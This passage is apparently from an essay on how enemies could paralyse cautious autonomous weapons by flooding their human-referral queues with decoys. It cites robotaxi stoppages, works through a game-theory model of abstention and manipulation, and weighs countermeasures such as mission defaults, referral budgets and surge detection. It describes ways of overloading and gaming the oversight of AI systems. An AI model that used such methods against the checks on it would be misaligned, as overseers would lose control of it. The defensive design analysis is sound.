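These reports mostly concern pilots, air-defence crews and intelligence analysts, and none describes a fielded AI system that an enemy paralysed by exploiting its caution. Such a failure could be hard for outsiders to notice, because a drone that wrongly holds fire leaves no strike site to investigate and its owner has good reason to keep quiet. The shortage of public examples is therefore only weak evidence that the attack wouldn't work.

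Driverless taxis provide a civilian example. In July 2023, activists in San Francisco found that placing a traffic cone on a taxi's bonnet made it stop until somebody took the cone off. The cone was cheap, and the car's fallback of staying put suited the activists, who wanted the cars off the streets.

The other case, a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, involved no attacker. Many of Waymo's taxis stopped at junctions where the traffic lights had gone dark. Waymo said its cars could treat such a junction as a four-way stop but sometimes sent staff requests to confirm that it was safe. The power cut caused a spike in these requests, and the backlog delayed the answers. This is close to what the queue calculation predicts when one cause triggers many referrals at once. The stopped taxis obstructed traffic, but a weapon that waits for an answer may lose its target or let a missile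 through.

### A model in which abstaining deters manipulation

A result from game theory seems to contradict the paralysis argument. *When In Doubt, Abstain* (Alkarmi, Huang and Liu, 2025) models a decision-maker who announces a rule for when to accept an applicant, reject them or abstain. Applicants then decide whether to spend resources on changing how they look, without changing what they are. An applicant gains 1 from acceptance and nothing from rejection or abstention. The decision-maker loses 1 for each error and a smaller amount, c, for each abstention.

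The best abstention rule never leaves the decision-maker worse off than having no option to abstain. The decision-maker can always choose never to abstain, which gives the same result as not having the option, so the best rule must do at least as well.

Their worked example shows how abstaining can also deter manipulation. Applicants' true scores are spread evenly from −2 to 2, and only those above 0 deserve acceptance. Suppose changing a score takes enough effort that nobody will shift it by more than 1. Without abstention, every applicant between −1 and 0 raises their score to 0 and is accepted. These are a quarter of all applicants, so the average loss is 0.25.

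Now suppose the decision-maker abstains on every score between −1 and 1. An undeserving applicant would have to reach 1 to be accepted, which is too far to be worthwhile, so none of them tries. Deserving applicants between 0 and 1 are close enough to gain from moving up to 1, so they do. The decision-maker then abstains only on the quarter of applicants between −1 and 0. If c is 0.3, the average loss falls from 0.25 to 0.075.

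Abstaining deters manipulation only if manipulation is hard. If applicants are willing to shift their scores by more than 4, they can reach any score on the scale, and the average loss is 0.5 with or without abstention. When manipulation is moderately hard, abstaining can increase the average amount of manipulation by undeserving applicants. Odd-looking objects are cheap, so the deterrent would probably be weak on a battlefield, even against an enemy who wanted acceptance.

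A more basic difference is that the enemy in the paralysis argument wants the system to abstain. Suppose the scores above 0 in the same example belong to real targets, whose crews gain only if the system abstains. The system still abstains on scores from −1 to 1, so every crew whose target would score between 1 and 2 lowers that score to just below 1. The system now abstains on three-quarters of all objects, and the average loss is 0.225. If it never abstained, these crews would have nothing to gain from manipulation, and the loss would be zero.

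The theorem still holds in this reversed version, but the best rule is now never to abstain. That rule is too extreme for real use, because an enemy would usually be just as satisfied with a wrong "not a target" label. If the system never abstained, targets between 0 and 1 could disguise themselves as something harmless, and the loss would return to 0.25. A designer therefore has to know which outcome the enemy wants, and the enemy may accept either.

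The model also assigns the same penalty c to every abstention. In the fleet's queue, each extra referral delays all the others, so each abstention does more harm as the enemy forces more of them.

### Designs that resist paralysis

Designers have several possible replies, and each one moves some of the risk to somebody else.

The most direct countermeasure is to **set the default by mission**, so that the system's action when the operator doesn't respond doesn't automatically help the enemy. A battery protecting a power station could fire at the last moment, while a drone hunting lorries holds fire. Faced with a doubtful object, the battery then risks wasting an interceptor on a decoy instead of letting the power station be hit. But this puts friendly aircrews and airline passengers at greater risk, because their aircraft might also look doubtful on radar. Holding the drone's fire protects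 civilians but leaves friendly troops to face any launcher that escapes. An enemy who learns the defaults can also exploit them by sending convincing decoys against the battery and odd ones against the drone.

A **referral budget** limits how many flags from any one sector reach the operator. Suppose a fleet watches eight sectors that each normally produce about three flags an hour, and the enemy adds decoys that produce ten more an hour in one sector. Without a budget, the operator gets about 35 flags an hour and never catches up. With a limit of five flags an hour per sector, the total is at most about 27, and the average wait stays below 20 minutes.

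The drawback falls on the attacked sector, where about eight of the 13 flags each hour never reach an operator. If the system sends the first five for review, the enemy can fill those places with rubbish and then move the launcher. Choosing five at random gives the launcher about a 38% chance of review whenever it appears. The system applies its default to flags that aren't reviewed, which puts troops in that sector at risk if the default is to hold fire, and civilians there at risk if it is to strike.

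A surge of flags can also warn the commander. Even if nobody can tell which heap hides a launcher, 30 new heaps in one valley suggest that somebody is interested in it, and the commander can send another sensor or call in more operators. Five extra flags an hour are enough to overload the operator, but an attack that small is hard to detect in hourly counts, because nearly one ordinary hour in five has 30 or more flags by chance. It is easier to detect over an eight-hour shift, when it would raise the total from about 200 to 240. Independent false alarms would produce a total that high in fewer than one shift in 200.

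The enemy can exploit this response by creating a surge where nothing is happening, which leaves friendly troops elsewhere with less protection. The warning could also endanger civilians, because a column of refugees with tarpaulins over their carts might cause the same surge. A surge should therefore prompt a closer look, but it should not lower the standard for attacking anything in the area.

**Unpredictable thresholds** make it harder for the enemy to know which objects the system will flag. They help most when the enemy has altered an object just enough to cross a known threshold, but do little against a heap of branches whose anomaly score is far beyond any threshold the system might use.

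A system could also ignore some flags at random. Ignoring a fifth of them would cut the average wait in the four-decoy attack from 66 minutes to about seven. But the system would also ignore a fifth of the flags on real manipulated vehicles, and the crew of a friendly vehicle might depend on one of those checks. Random rules are also harder to test and to defend after an accident, because the system may treat two identical vehicles differently. Randomizing only extra checks would be safer, because chance could then add a check but never permit a strike that the ordinary rules forbid.

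The last option is to **act under doubt**, so that an anomaly flag no longer delays the response. This can be reasonable when drones are attacking a city, and Ukraine's interception figures suggest that its crews generally shoot at drones that might be decoys. Acting under doubt uses up ammunition, endangers friendly aircraft, and drops debris on the people below.

The same policy would be reckless for the drone in the strike example, where a wrong strike does far more harm than a missed target. Much of that harm would fall on civilians, and the legal rules on doubt still apply when the enemy created the doubt. The enemy could also exploit a drone that strikes when in doubt by placing odd-looking decoys near a clinic to provoke a strike that causes outrage.
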